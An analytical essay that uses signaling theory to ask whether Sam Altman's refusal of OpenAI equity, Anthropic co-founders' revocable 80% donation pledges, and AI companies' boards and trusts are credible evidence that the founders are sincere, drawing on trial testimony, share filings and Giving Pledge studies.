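Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman and Brockman for abandoning the nonprofit's purpose and enriching themselves. The Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that Brockman testified at the trial that spring that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of a company investors then valued at $852 billion, and that he had not put any of his own money into it. Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?* puts the stake of another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, at $30 billion to $35 billion. It also describes a leaked shareholder table that lists Altman's holding as "TBD", though a leaked table is much weaker evidence than testimony.

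Altman confirmed in court that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, but he does have an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he used to run and which invested in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he also said he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

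### The cost he could have expected

Suppose that in 2019 a founder's stake in OpenAI had a 1% chance of eventually being worth $30 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing. The expected cost of turning it down would then be $0.3 billion. In the founder model's starting case, a sacrifice has to cost more than $5 billion to deter a strategic founder, which is almost 17 times what Altman's refusal would have cost. The chance of success would have to be above one in six for his refusal to cost more than $5 billion.

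The result depends heavily on two guesses, the odds and the size of the prize, so the next table gives the average cost of refusing for several combinations. The $60 billion column is roughly what the 7% stake discussed in 2024 would be worth at the 2026 valuation, ignoring later share sales.

| Chance of success as seen in 2019 | Prize of $1bn | Prize of $30bn | Prize of $60bn |
|---|---|---|---|
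| 1% | $0.01bn | $0.3bn | $0.6bn |
| 5% | $0.05bn | $1.5bn | $3bn |
| 20% | $0.2bn | $6bn | $12bn |

Only the two largest figures in the bottom row exceed $5 billion.

The evidence about what the founders expected is thin and mixed. In December 2018 Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI had a zero-percent chance of mattering against rivals such as Google's DeepMind unless it overhauled itself completely, and Altman later cited the email in court (Quartz, 2026). But Musk may have been too gloomy, since he had left OpenAI's board that year after the other founders refused to let him run it. OpenAI also did overhaul itself three months after the email. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new company within six months of the overhaul, which it would hardly have done if it had put the odds of success at one in a hundred, unless it expected an enormous return.

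Brockman wrote in his private journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer read the line in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). So at least one founder was imagining a fortune two years before Altman refused equity, though Brockman's turned out to be about thirty times larger than the one he imagined. Caps also limited what a stake could be worth. OpenAI negotiated them separately with each holder, and nobody has published the cap that Altman would have had. Someone who expected the caps to last would have given little weight to a $30 billion outcome, but OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might change the arrangement.

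On these figures, if trust was worth $5 billion, the refusal probably cost too little to separate a sincere founder from a strategic one. But that value is also doubtful. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees in 2019, and much of what a founder gains from being trusted, such as leeway from regulators and a place among world leaders, would come only if the company succeeded. If all of it depended on success, a strategic founder would be swapping a 1% chance of $30 billion for a 1% chance of trust worth $5 billion, which would be a bad trade whatever the chance of success.

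Some benefits of trust arrive early. Staff may join a company because its chief executive is not in it for money, and the founder may enjoy being admired even if the company fails. If the company has a 1% chance of success, refusing equity costs $0.3 billion on average and brings later trust worth $0.05 billion on average. So refusing still separates the two kinds of founder if the early benefits are worth less than $0.25 billion to a strategic one.

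The reputational benefits of refusing equity may well have been small in 2019. The main reaction Semafor reports from that year came from investors and was unfavorable. OpenAI's announcement that March does not mention that Altman had refused shares, and Semafor's account four years later relied on people familiar with the matter. A founder seeking esteem would have had good reason to mention it in the announcement. Altman talked about it freely once OpenAI was famous, but he had already made the choice by then. The early lack of publicity is the best evidence in the record that he did not refuse the shares for show.

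### What made refusing easier

Altman's wealth reduces the cost further. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a longevity company. He said the two investments took all his liquid net worth, according to Fortune (2024). If he already had about that much, $555 million, in 2019, and each doubling of his wealth was worth the same to him, then winning $30 billion would have meant 5.8 doublings. A 1% chance of winning it was worth 0.058 of a doubling, so he should have been willing to sell that chance for about 4% of his wealth, or $23 million.

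The figure is only as reliable as its assumptions, but it is far below $0.3 billion, because a cautious person values a small chance at a fortune at much less than its average payoff. Altman's gifts to OpenAI may have cost him nearly as much. If "a multiple" meant three times, he gave away $15 million in all, and that loss was certain. The gifts get far less attention than his refusal of equity.

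Altman's forgone equity would also be a weaker signal if the law or OpenAI's rules had forbidden a chief executive to own shares, because founders of both kinds would have complied. Some accounts come close to saying that such a ban existed. Forsal's *CEO OpenAI zarabia 6 tys. dol. miesięcznie i nie posiada akcji firmy*, a Polish summary of a CNBC report, says that Altman turned down shares because OpenAI needed a majority of non-shareholders on its board to have nonprofit status.

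The rules OpenAI published in 2019 were looser than that. They allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes, which meant up to three of the eight then on the board. The three employees on the board, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, could all have held stakes as long as none of the five outside directors did. One outside director, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation among the investors, and if OpenAI counted its stake as his, only two other directors could have held stakes. Even then, Altman could have taken a stake by giving up his board seat.

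Altman kept his board seat, and refusing equity let him vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and staff. Only directors without a stake could vote on those decisions. That vote would appeal both to a sincere founder and to one who wants power, so refusing equity under these rules only helps to rule out a founder who mainly wanted money.

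Altman could also change his mind. If in 2019 he thought there was an even chance that the board would later offer him a similar stake, the expected cost of refusing falls by half, to $0.15 billion. The chance of a later grant matters more after ChatGPT, when the value of a stake was no longer speculative. A founder who permanently turned down 7% of a $150 billion company in 2024 would have lost $10.5 billion, more than twice the model's lower limit of $5 billion. If the same founder thought there was an 80% chance of an equal grant later, the expected loss would be only $2.1 billion. It would exceed $5 billion only if the founder thought the chance was below about 52%.

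The public record doesn't settle whether Altman turned anything down in 2024 or 2025, since Taylor described discussions rather than an offer. A strategic founder also had reasons to wait. Celebrity Net Worth argues that a large award to Altman would have given Musk a "smoking gun" for his lawsuit, which is plausible, since Musk accused him of converting a charity for personal gain. The judge removed that obstacle by dismissing the case in May 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the next month, according to Fortune (2026), and boards of public companies usually pay their chief executives partly in shares. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI has since ruled out listing in 2026 but still plans to list. If Altman accepts a large grant around the time of the listing, his years without shares will look more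 like a delay than a sacrifice.

### Helion

Altman's other investments could have offset some of what he gave up, if OpenAI's business raised their value. A document shown at the trial listed more than $2 billion in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The document valued his stake in Helion, about a third of the company, at $1.7 billion at the end of 2025.

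Altman testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement giving OpenAI the chance to buy power in the future. He chaired Helion's board until March 2026, while spending what he called "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, according to GeekWire.

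The largest proposal came in 2026. Helion was running short of cash, and Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman's one-third stake would have been worth roughly $11 billion after allowing for the new shares. On paper he would have gained more than $9 billion, almost as much as the 7% stake in OpenAI would have been worth in 2024.

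OpenAI refused to invest, but it agreed to a deal under which it may buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, about what 25 Hoover Dams produce. Helion has yet to show that its technology can deliver commercial power. According to the Journal's sources, Helion mentioned the contract to investors when it tried to raise a smaller sum at a $15 billion valuation. At that price, Altman's third would be worth nearly $5 billion, a gain of about $3 billion.

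Even if OpenAI's support explained the whole rise, it would return only about a tenth of the $30 billion that a stake like Brockman's is worth. In the founder model, the smallest sacrifice that deters a strategic founder would then rise from $5 billion to about $5.6 billion. The refused deal would have brought a gain of more than $9 billion and raised that minimum to about $7 billion. Neither change is large enough to decide whether Altman's refusal was informative.

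The dates also make Helion a poor explanation for Altman's refusal of OpenAI shares in 2019. He had invested in Helion by 2015, but he put in the $375 million two years after the refusal, and more than a year after that he raised with OpenAI's board the idea of a partnership. Helion could have made the refusal cheap only if he had foreseen the larger investment and the partnership while OpenAI was still a research lab with almost no products.

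A receiver can learn more about Altman's incentives since then from his stake in Helion. Refusing shares was supposed to leave him without a financial reason to stray from the mission, but owning a third of a company that sells to OpenAI, or hopes to, gives him one. Equity in OpenAI would not have removed it. With a 7% stake, he would have borne at most $35 million if the whole $500 million investment had been lost, against a paper gain of more than $9 billion. OpenAI was protected in this case because other people could say no and did.

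Altman's defense is that he recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Asked in court what that meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That would still let him propose a transaction and recommend it. The proposed investment unnerved some OpenAI employees who were told of it, according to the Journal, and some stayed out of the online discussion for fear that their words would end up in court. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May about the proposal and other possible conflicts of interest.

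None of this proves that he backed Helion to get rich. He has said that most of his spare wealth went into fusion and longevity research, and a sincere founder who thought AI would need vast amounts of clean power might also have invested in fusion. But a receiver can no longer infer from his lack of OpenAI shares that he has no financial interest.

### A sacrifice that cost him trust

In October 2026 Vanity Fair published an interview in which Altman called holding no equity a mistake and, "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing". He said he had once been very motivated by money but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. For this reason, he said, he wished he had just taken the stock. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", Dina reports. He added that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark.

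Altman repeated his regret about not taking equity to the podcaster Raj Shamani. He said he had made the decision for what then seemed good reasons, but it had confused people because it didn't fit the usual idea of why someone starts a company, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). At the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Greg Brockman said he had urged Altman to take equity when they were setting up the company, one of the few points on which they disagreed. NDTV Profit reported that Altman replied, "I should have listened to Greg".

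Signaling theory can explain how a sacrifice might destroy trust even when it is good evidence of sincerity. Suppose a receiver thinks that 800 of every 1,000 founders mainly want money, 100 put the mission first and 100 want power, and that these groups refuse equity at rates of 1%, 20% and 40%.

| What founders want | Number of founders | Number who refuse equity | Share of all who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
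| Money | 800 | 8 | 12% |
| The mission | 100 | 20 | 29% |
| Power | 100 | 40 | 59% |

When the receiver sees a founder refuse equity, the chance that the founder is sincere rises from 10% to 29%, and the chance that the founder wants power rises from 10% to 59%. Many people are comfortable with a founder who wants to get rich, because they understand the motive and can predict what it will lead to. Such a receiver was 90% sure that the founder was acceptable before the refusal, and only 41% sure afterward. A receiver who distrusts the desire for money as much as the desire for power would be reassured.

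Hindsight may have made this worse. Outsiders in 2026 see a man who apparently gave up $30 billion, rather than a founder who passed up a long shot he might have sold for $23 million. Since hardly anyone would give up $30 billion, they look for a hidden payment. Some candidates came up at the trial. Tech Brew reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by saying he had no equity, given his indirect interest through Y Combinator. Altman calls that interest a "tiny, tiny sliver", and it can't explain why he refused a stake worth billions, but it did allow an opponent to present his claim of disinterest as false.

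Brockman's experience suggests that Altman would still have faced suspicion if he had taken the shares. Molo asked Brockman why he had not given most of his fortune to the nonprofit. Brockman also disclosed that he held part of Altman's family investment office, a share worth $10 million when Altman gave it to him in 2017, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Musk's team argued that such ties had led Brockman to support Altman. But a rival in a lawsuit is an unusually hostile receiver of the signal, and would have found a bad motive for either choice. Investors' views are a better test of whether Altman would have gained by taking equity. He and OpenAI's finance chief told staff in 2024 that investors were concerned that he had none.

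Altman's regret is weak evidence about his motives, because expressing it does him little harm and may help him. A chief executive who expects to take his company public, and who might accept a share award when he does, would like investors and the public to see that award as correcting an old mistake. But a founder who wanted only to look selfless would hardly have told Vanity Fair that power was closer to the truth than money. Paul Graham and others had already said much the same about him, so the admission probably did him less harm in 2026 than it would have in front of the Senate.

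## Whether Anthropic's revocable donation pledges carry a cost

Altman turned down shares in OpenAI before anyone knew what they would be worth, while Anthropic's seven co-founders kept their shares and promised to give most of them away. The co-founders' sacrifice is easier to value because Anthropic's shares now trade every day, but nearly all of it is still to come, and they can change their minds.

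### The promise and its wording

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the economic problems AI will cause, and regretted that many of them, especially in the tech industry, had come to see philanthropy as useless or fraudulent. He cited as counterexamples the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS program, which he credited with saving tens of millions of lives. He wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", a passage quoted by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*.

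A founder could also have published the same essay for strategic reasons. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and people who fear losing their jobs may be more tolerant of an AI billionaire who has promised to give the money away.

Some of the founders made a smaller promise long before they were rich. As a student in 2010, Amodei became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to charity, according to *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. Two other co-founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have made the same pledge. A student wins little public esteem by joining a group of 42 people, so Amodei's membership is better evidence of his motives than what he has written as a chief executive. It isn't conclusive, because Sam Bankman-Fried,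 the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who later went to prison for fraud, belonged to the same group.

The 80% pledge is narrower in Anthropic's share filing than in the essay. The filing commits the founders to dedicate 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to charitable causes, The Straits Times reports. For people whose fortunes consist almost entirely of Anthropic shares, equity and wealth are nearly the same until they sell. A founder who sold half of her shares, kept the cash and gave away 80% of the rest would have given away 40% of her original stake, and she could say that she had kept the pledge as worded in the filing.

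The filing also describes the pledges as revocable and not legally binding, according to Takvim. The Swedish report *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from Dagens PS, calls them voluntary and revocable.

### The sums at the offer price

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. According to Financial Express, each founder held between 240 and 245 million shares before the offering and sold 3,378,378 of them in it. The next table gives the value for a founder with 240 million.

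| | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Held before the offering | 240 million | $19.9bn |
| Pledged to charity (80%) | 192 million | $15.9bn |
| Left for the founder (20%) | 48 million | $4.0bn |
| Sold in the offering | 3.4 million | $0.28bn |

The seven founders' pledges total about $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The share price has been above and below $83 since the offering, so these sums change daily.

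When the founders' pledge made news in January, Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, although Anthropic was already discussing a much higher valuation with investors. At the offer price, a founder who kept the pledge and gave away 80% of her wealth would still have more than $3.7 billion.

Giving away the rest would still be a large sacrifice. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a founder, she loses 2.3 doublings by going from $20 billion to $4 billion. The 1% chance of $30 billion used earlier to illustrate what Altman turned down in 2019 was worth only 0.058 of a doubling. On these assumptions, a founder who keeps the pledge would give up about 40 times as much as Altman did. But Altman actually passed up his stake, while the pledge does not yet bind the founders.

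Each founder has turned only 1.4% of their holding into cash, but that amounts to $280 million, and nothing obliges them to donate it.

### What breaking the promise would cost

In the founder model, a pledge deters strategic founders poorly if they are unlikely to pay. Revocability weakens the pledge further, because a founder can wait to decide until she knows how much paying would cost her. Suppose that a strategic founder's pledged shares are worth $16 billion in ten years. If the disgrace of breaking her promise would hurt her as much as losing $2 billion, she will break it. If the disgrace would hurt as much as losing $20 billion, she will pay. The pledge therefore never hurts her more than the disgrace would.

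The pledge's cost to a strategic founder therefore depends on how much it would hurt her to be seen breaking it, not on the $16 billion. If that would hurt as much as losing $2 billion, promising 99% would have cost her no more than promising 50%, unless people are angrier about larger broken promises. In the model's starting case, where trust is worth $5 billion, the pledge could deter her only if the disgrace hurt more than losing $5 billion.

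How much a founder loses by breaking her pledge depends partly on when she breaks it. While she still needs recruits, investors and lenient regulators, she would lose trust that helps her win them over, but after retiring she would lose only her good name. She may also avoid most of the damage by never announcing that she has changed her mind. If a pledge has no deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether a founder is waiting for the right moment or has decided not to give.

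Anthropic's founders would probably lose more than most by breaking their pledges. More than 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, Dagens PS reports, citing the Financial Times, and people who take such promises seriously are likely to resent a founder who doesn't. Seven founders made the same pledge as one another, so one who dropped it would look bad beside the other six. Amodei has also criticized rich people's cynicism, which would make breaking his own pledge more embarrassing. But pressure from staff is strongest while the company needs them and they still care, and many of them are about to become rich enough to leave.

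### What happened to the Giving Pledge

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers publicly promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills, but no court can enforce the promise. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, estimated how many signers had kept it.

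They counted 256 signers, treating a couple or family as one, and focused on the 57 Americans who signed in 2010 and the 22 American signers who had died, whatever year they signed. For each signer, they divided lifetime giving by the sum of that giving and the remaining fortune. Someone who had given away $1 billion and still had $3 billion would score 25%. They took living signers' fortunes from Forbes and donation figures from foundations' tax returns, press reports and rankings of large donors.

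Of the 22 signers who had died, eight had given away at least half, counting bequests. The average was 43%. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion before he died. The hotel heir Barron Hilton gave 77%, just short of the share that Anthropic's founders have promised.

Of the 2010 signers, 32 were still alive and billionaires. Only one couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half of their wealth, about 62%. The 32 had given away 17.8% of their combined wealth on average, and their fortunes had grown by 283% since they signed.

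Living signers of the Giving Pledge can still keep their promise in their wills. The headline finding of *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025), that only nine of 256 had followed through, therefore treats people who still have time to give as if they had failed. The calculation also covers only those who were still billionaires. By the study's estimate, seven of the 2010 signers had dropped below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away, and those are the people most likely to have kept their word.

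Signers who have died are a fairer test, but there are few of them and some of their estates are unsettled. The study puts 13 of the 22 below half and eight above, leaving one unaccounted for. Its wealth totals are also inconsistent, with $43.4 billion for all 22 but $59 billion for the 14 of them who signed in 2010.

The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the study relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The complaint about omitted gifts seems mistaken, because Collins and colleagues count them, and estimate that private foundations received $164 billion of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers gave. The complaint about incomplete data is fair. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants, don't have to name the people who give to them, and some billionaires give through private companies that disclose even less, so true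 giving is probably higher than the study found.

Collins doesn't want the Giving Pledge to close. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had set a bar for billionaire donors, and he blamed the way the economy is organized for their fortunes growing faster than their giving (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, 2025). In March 2026, Buffett called the pledge "quite a success" (Shibu, 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*).

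Neither side compared signers with similar billionaires who never signed, and a receiver would need that comparison to know whether signing predicts giving. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett. One case proves little, but it is a reminder that people who intend to give can do so without a pledge.

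Signers have also reduced what they owe without openly breaking the promise. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made a fortune in aviation safety, moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs. His will left money to charity only if there was an estate tax when he died. The tax had lapsed in 2010 but was back in force by his death in 2012, so charities got the money.

Others have left the Giving Pledge. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed in 2019 and quietly withdrew in 2024, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, "amended" his pledge with for-profit projects in mind. The investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signers to withdraw and dismissed the organization as an "Epstein-adjacent, fake Boomer club", according to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon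 The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026). Breaking a pledge may even win admirers in Thiel's circle. Anthropic's founders recruit from a different circle, but a strategic founder who heard of these exits would have little reason to expect that breaking her own pledge would ruin her.

The Anthropic pledge is easier to check than the Giving Pledge in one respect. Giving Pledge signers promise a share of a fortune whose size outsiders can only estimate, and which may grow faster than they give. If the Anthropic founders' 80% refers to the shares they held at the offering, they have pledged a fixed number of shares, and a rising share price doesn't make the pledge harder to fulfill.

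### Firmer gifts, and who pays for them

Giving shares to a donor-advised fund binds a donor much more than a pledge does, because the donor can't take the shares back. The donor gives them to the charity that runs the account, can claim a tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organizations should get the money. But no law sets a deadline for the account to pay out, and outsiders usually can't see which grants a particular donor recommended.

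Financial Express reports that donor-advised funds already hold 4,621,120 Anthropic shares that Amodei votes under irrevocable proxies. At $83 a share, they are worth about $384 million. If he donated them himself, he has permanently given up more money than he took in cash from the offering, although the shares equal only 2.4% of those he has pledged. They carry about 0.03% of the total votes, too few to affect who controls the company. The arrangement shows that shares can pass permanently to charity while a founder keeps the votes.

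Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, went much further. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The transfer was easier for them than it would be for a founder, because they didn't have to run the company afterwards.

Employees have also pledged shares. For each share they donate, Anthropic contributes three if the employee has been there longer and one if the employee is newer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30, 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion, depending on the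 share price and on whether employees follow through.

The match gives charities more money, but it makes each employee's gift a weaker signal. Without it, an employee who donates a $100 share for the charity's sake alone must value a dollar in the charity's hands at least as much as a dollar of her own. With a three-to-one match, her $100 becomes $400, so she only has to value the charity's dollar at 25 cents. Pledging also brings influence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as giving employees special Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

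The employee gives up her own shares, but the company's matching shares come at the expense of everyone who owns part of it. So do the shares committed to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which are 5% of the company's total, or nearly 850 million shares worth about $71 billion at $83 each. The fund is meant to spread the benefits of AI, and its first commitment was $200 million for research on how AI affects workers.

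A receiver can infer little about the founders from the fund, even though it looks generous. They own about a tenth of the company between them, so they bear about a tenth of the cost, or roughly $1 billion each. If a founder later gave away 80% of her stake, she would bear only $200 million of that herself, and her charities would receive less by the remaining amount.

Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund is also less final than a donation. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic could probably change the purpose of any money the fund has not yet given away. The fund's rules bar it from paying for lobbying or political contributions, and its shares carry no votes while it holds them. If the board agrees, the fund may receive another 2% of Anthropic's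 shares each time the valuation rises by a further 50%.

| | What is given up, at about $83 a share | By whom | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $16bn each, at some future date | Each founder | Yes |
| Shares in donor-advised funds | $384m in the accounts whose shares Amodei votes | Whoever donated them | No, but the donor still advises on grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $23bn (TechCrunch's estimate, at a higher price) | Employees | Not once they have handed the shares over |
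| Company match | About $53bn (same estimate) | All shareholders | Not once the charity has the shares |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71bn | All shareholders | Probably, until the fund spends it |

### Why a sincere founder might wait

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. Founders usually accept similar restrictions when a company goes public, so the failure of Anthropic's founders to donate billions in the first weeks after the offering is weak evidence that they won't keep their pledges.

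Giving away this much money well also takes years. The seven pledges together come to more than a quarter of the $392 billion that individual Americans gave to charity in 2024. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna founded, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. Kumar Garg, who heads the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A founder who rushed might fund many bad projects.

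Handing over shares early has other drawbacks. A founder who has given shares away can't use them later to defend the mission, for instance by putting money into the company in a crisis. American tax law limits how much a donor can deduct each year, so one very large gift may waste deductions that smaller gifts spread over several years would preserve. The Straits Times reports that a founder who sells too many shares can be removed from the group that casts the founders' joint vote. If donations count as sales, a founder who keeps the pledge quickly could lose that influence.

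These are good reasons to delay choosing charities, but weaker reasons to keep the pledge revocable. A founder can put shares into a donor-advised fund now, or as soon as the lock-up ends, and choose the charities over the next twenty years. The proxies that Amodei holds suggest a founder could keep the votes. Even during a lock-up, she could sign a contract with a charity to deliver the shares afterwards. But any binding arrangement would take away her freedom to spend the money on something else. A sincere founder might want that freedom in case the mission needs the money, and a strategic founder would want it for her own benefit, so a receiver can't tell them apart while both keep their pledges revocable.

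### Steps that would make the pledge costly

The most informative step would be a large, irreversible transfer by a founder. At $83 a share, the model's $5 billion threshold comes to about 60 million shares, a quarter of each founder's stake, so a founder could cross it without completing the pledge. The $384 million in donor-advised funds is about 8% of the threshold.

Tax relief increases the number of shares a founder must give away to lose a given amount. Collins and colleagues say that the richest donors can recover up to 74 cents in income, estate and capital gains taxes for every dollar they give. Few donors would recover that much on a gift of this size, but a founder who recovered 40 cents per dollar would have to give about 100 million shares before her loss exceeded $5 billion.

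Without transferring any shares, the founders could make the pledge harder to escape by publishing the number of shares it covers and a date for each part. If a founder promised 19 million shares a year for ten years, the public could check each year whether she had given them. Missing a year would embarrass her immediately, while she still needed people's trust, and she couldn't claim she was only waiting to give. The pledge would still only tie her hands, but more tightly than an undated one does.

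A founder may also get something back from a gift, depending on who receives it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. The gift would help children, but it would also please an administration with power over the company. A founder who gives to a foundation she runs keeps the influence that comes from deciding who gets grants. Gifts to organizations that she doesn't control and that can't help Anthropic are harder to explain as self-interest.

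Receivers will be able to check most of this in public filings. Directors and senior officers of American public companies must report gifts of their shares to the securities regulator within two business days. Once the lock-ups end, anyone will be able to compare the Amodeis' reported gifts with the roughly 190 million shares each has promised.

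## Whether founders who handed power to boards and trusts gave up control

Unlike giving away money, ceding control can restrain a founder even if she did it for selfish reasons. On one view, receivers of the signal should therefore worry less about whether founders are sincere and more about how firmly they have bound themselves, because a constraint still applies if a founder changes her mind, gives in to pressure or hands the company to a successor.

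Suppose a sincere founder has a 5% chance each year of losing her commitment or being replaced by someone who lacks it, and a board, if there is one, would stop an insincere leader 70% of the time. The table shows the chance that the mission is safe after ten years.

| Receiver's confidence that the founder is sincere today | Without a board | With a board |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 54% | 86% |
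| 100% | 60% | 88% |

A receiver who has a board to rely on and gives the founder a 50% chance of being sincere is better off than one who is certain the founder is sincere but has no board. This assumes the board does its job whoever runs the company. Real boards depend on their members being willing to act and on other people obeying them.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, is pessimistic on both counts. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the way companies lose their social aims under market pressure. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, since her few shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who foresee this may make the company pollute first, so that a bidder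 has nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can resist by writing the mission into the company's charter, giving some shares more votes than others, or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's, which shareholders can't easily replace.

The chapter argues that these defenses don't suit AI companies, because they restrain shareholders but not staff and suppliers. It calls staff and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any investor does, and the company can't run without them.

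### Four tests of ceded control

To judge whether a founder has really given up control, it helps to know whether the new body can stop or remove her, who chooses its members, whether she can take the power back, and what she lost by granting it.

How much a founder lost by ceding control depends largely on the other three answers. Suppose a strategic founder expects to gain $25 billion by abandoning the mission one day. Her expected loss is $25 billion times the chance that the board or trust tries to stop her, times the chance that its decision stands.

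| Arrangement | Chance the body acts | Chance its decision stands | Founder's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent members, no way back | 90% | 100% | $22.5bn |
| Independent members, even odds of overruling them | 90% | 50% | $11.3bn |
| Members who are her allies, even odds of overruling them | 30% | 50% | $3.8bn |

If the trust the founder gains by ceding control is worth $5 billion to her, she will cede it only when her allies fill the seats. That arrangement would block only 15% of attempts to abandon the mission, so it is weak evidence of her sincerity and a weak constraint. All three arrangements look the same to an outsider who doesn't know the terms, because in each the founder has given an outside body power over her company.

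### OpenAI's board and its foundation

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later after Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff campaigned for him.

The Harvard Law Review chapter attributes the reversal to what staff and Microsoft stood to lose. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, but after the dismissal investors began pulling out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. A sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly triple its $29 billion valuation a year earlier. Microsoft provided OpenAI's computing power and promised jobs to all its employees, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Although the directors didn't answer to shareholders,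 they couldn't run the company without its staff and Microsoft's computing power.

According to the chapter, this account is partly speculation. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board explained itself badly, and the events don't show how far money motivated them. Either way, the board had only formal power to remove the founder.

The episode also changed who held power. Most of the directors who had fired Altman left the board, and any future director who considers firing him will know that. The replacements for those who left came mainly from senior positions in government and the tech industry.

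Altman had helped to design the structure that let the board fire him, according to TIME. If he foresaw that staff and investors would take his side, he gave up little by accepting that structure. But he could hardly have been sure of their support when OpenAI had about a hundred employees and nobody was offering to buy their shares at such prices. He accepted more risk of losing his job for good than most founders with a majority of the votes do.

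When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said its foundation could appoint and remove the new company's directors. On paper, then, the nonprofit can still remove Altman through the board. He can't simply cancel that arrangement, because it rests on an agreement with state attorneys general, who oversee charities. But the agreement may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of going public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

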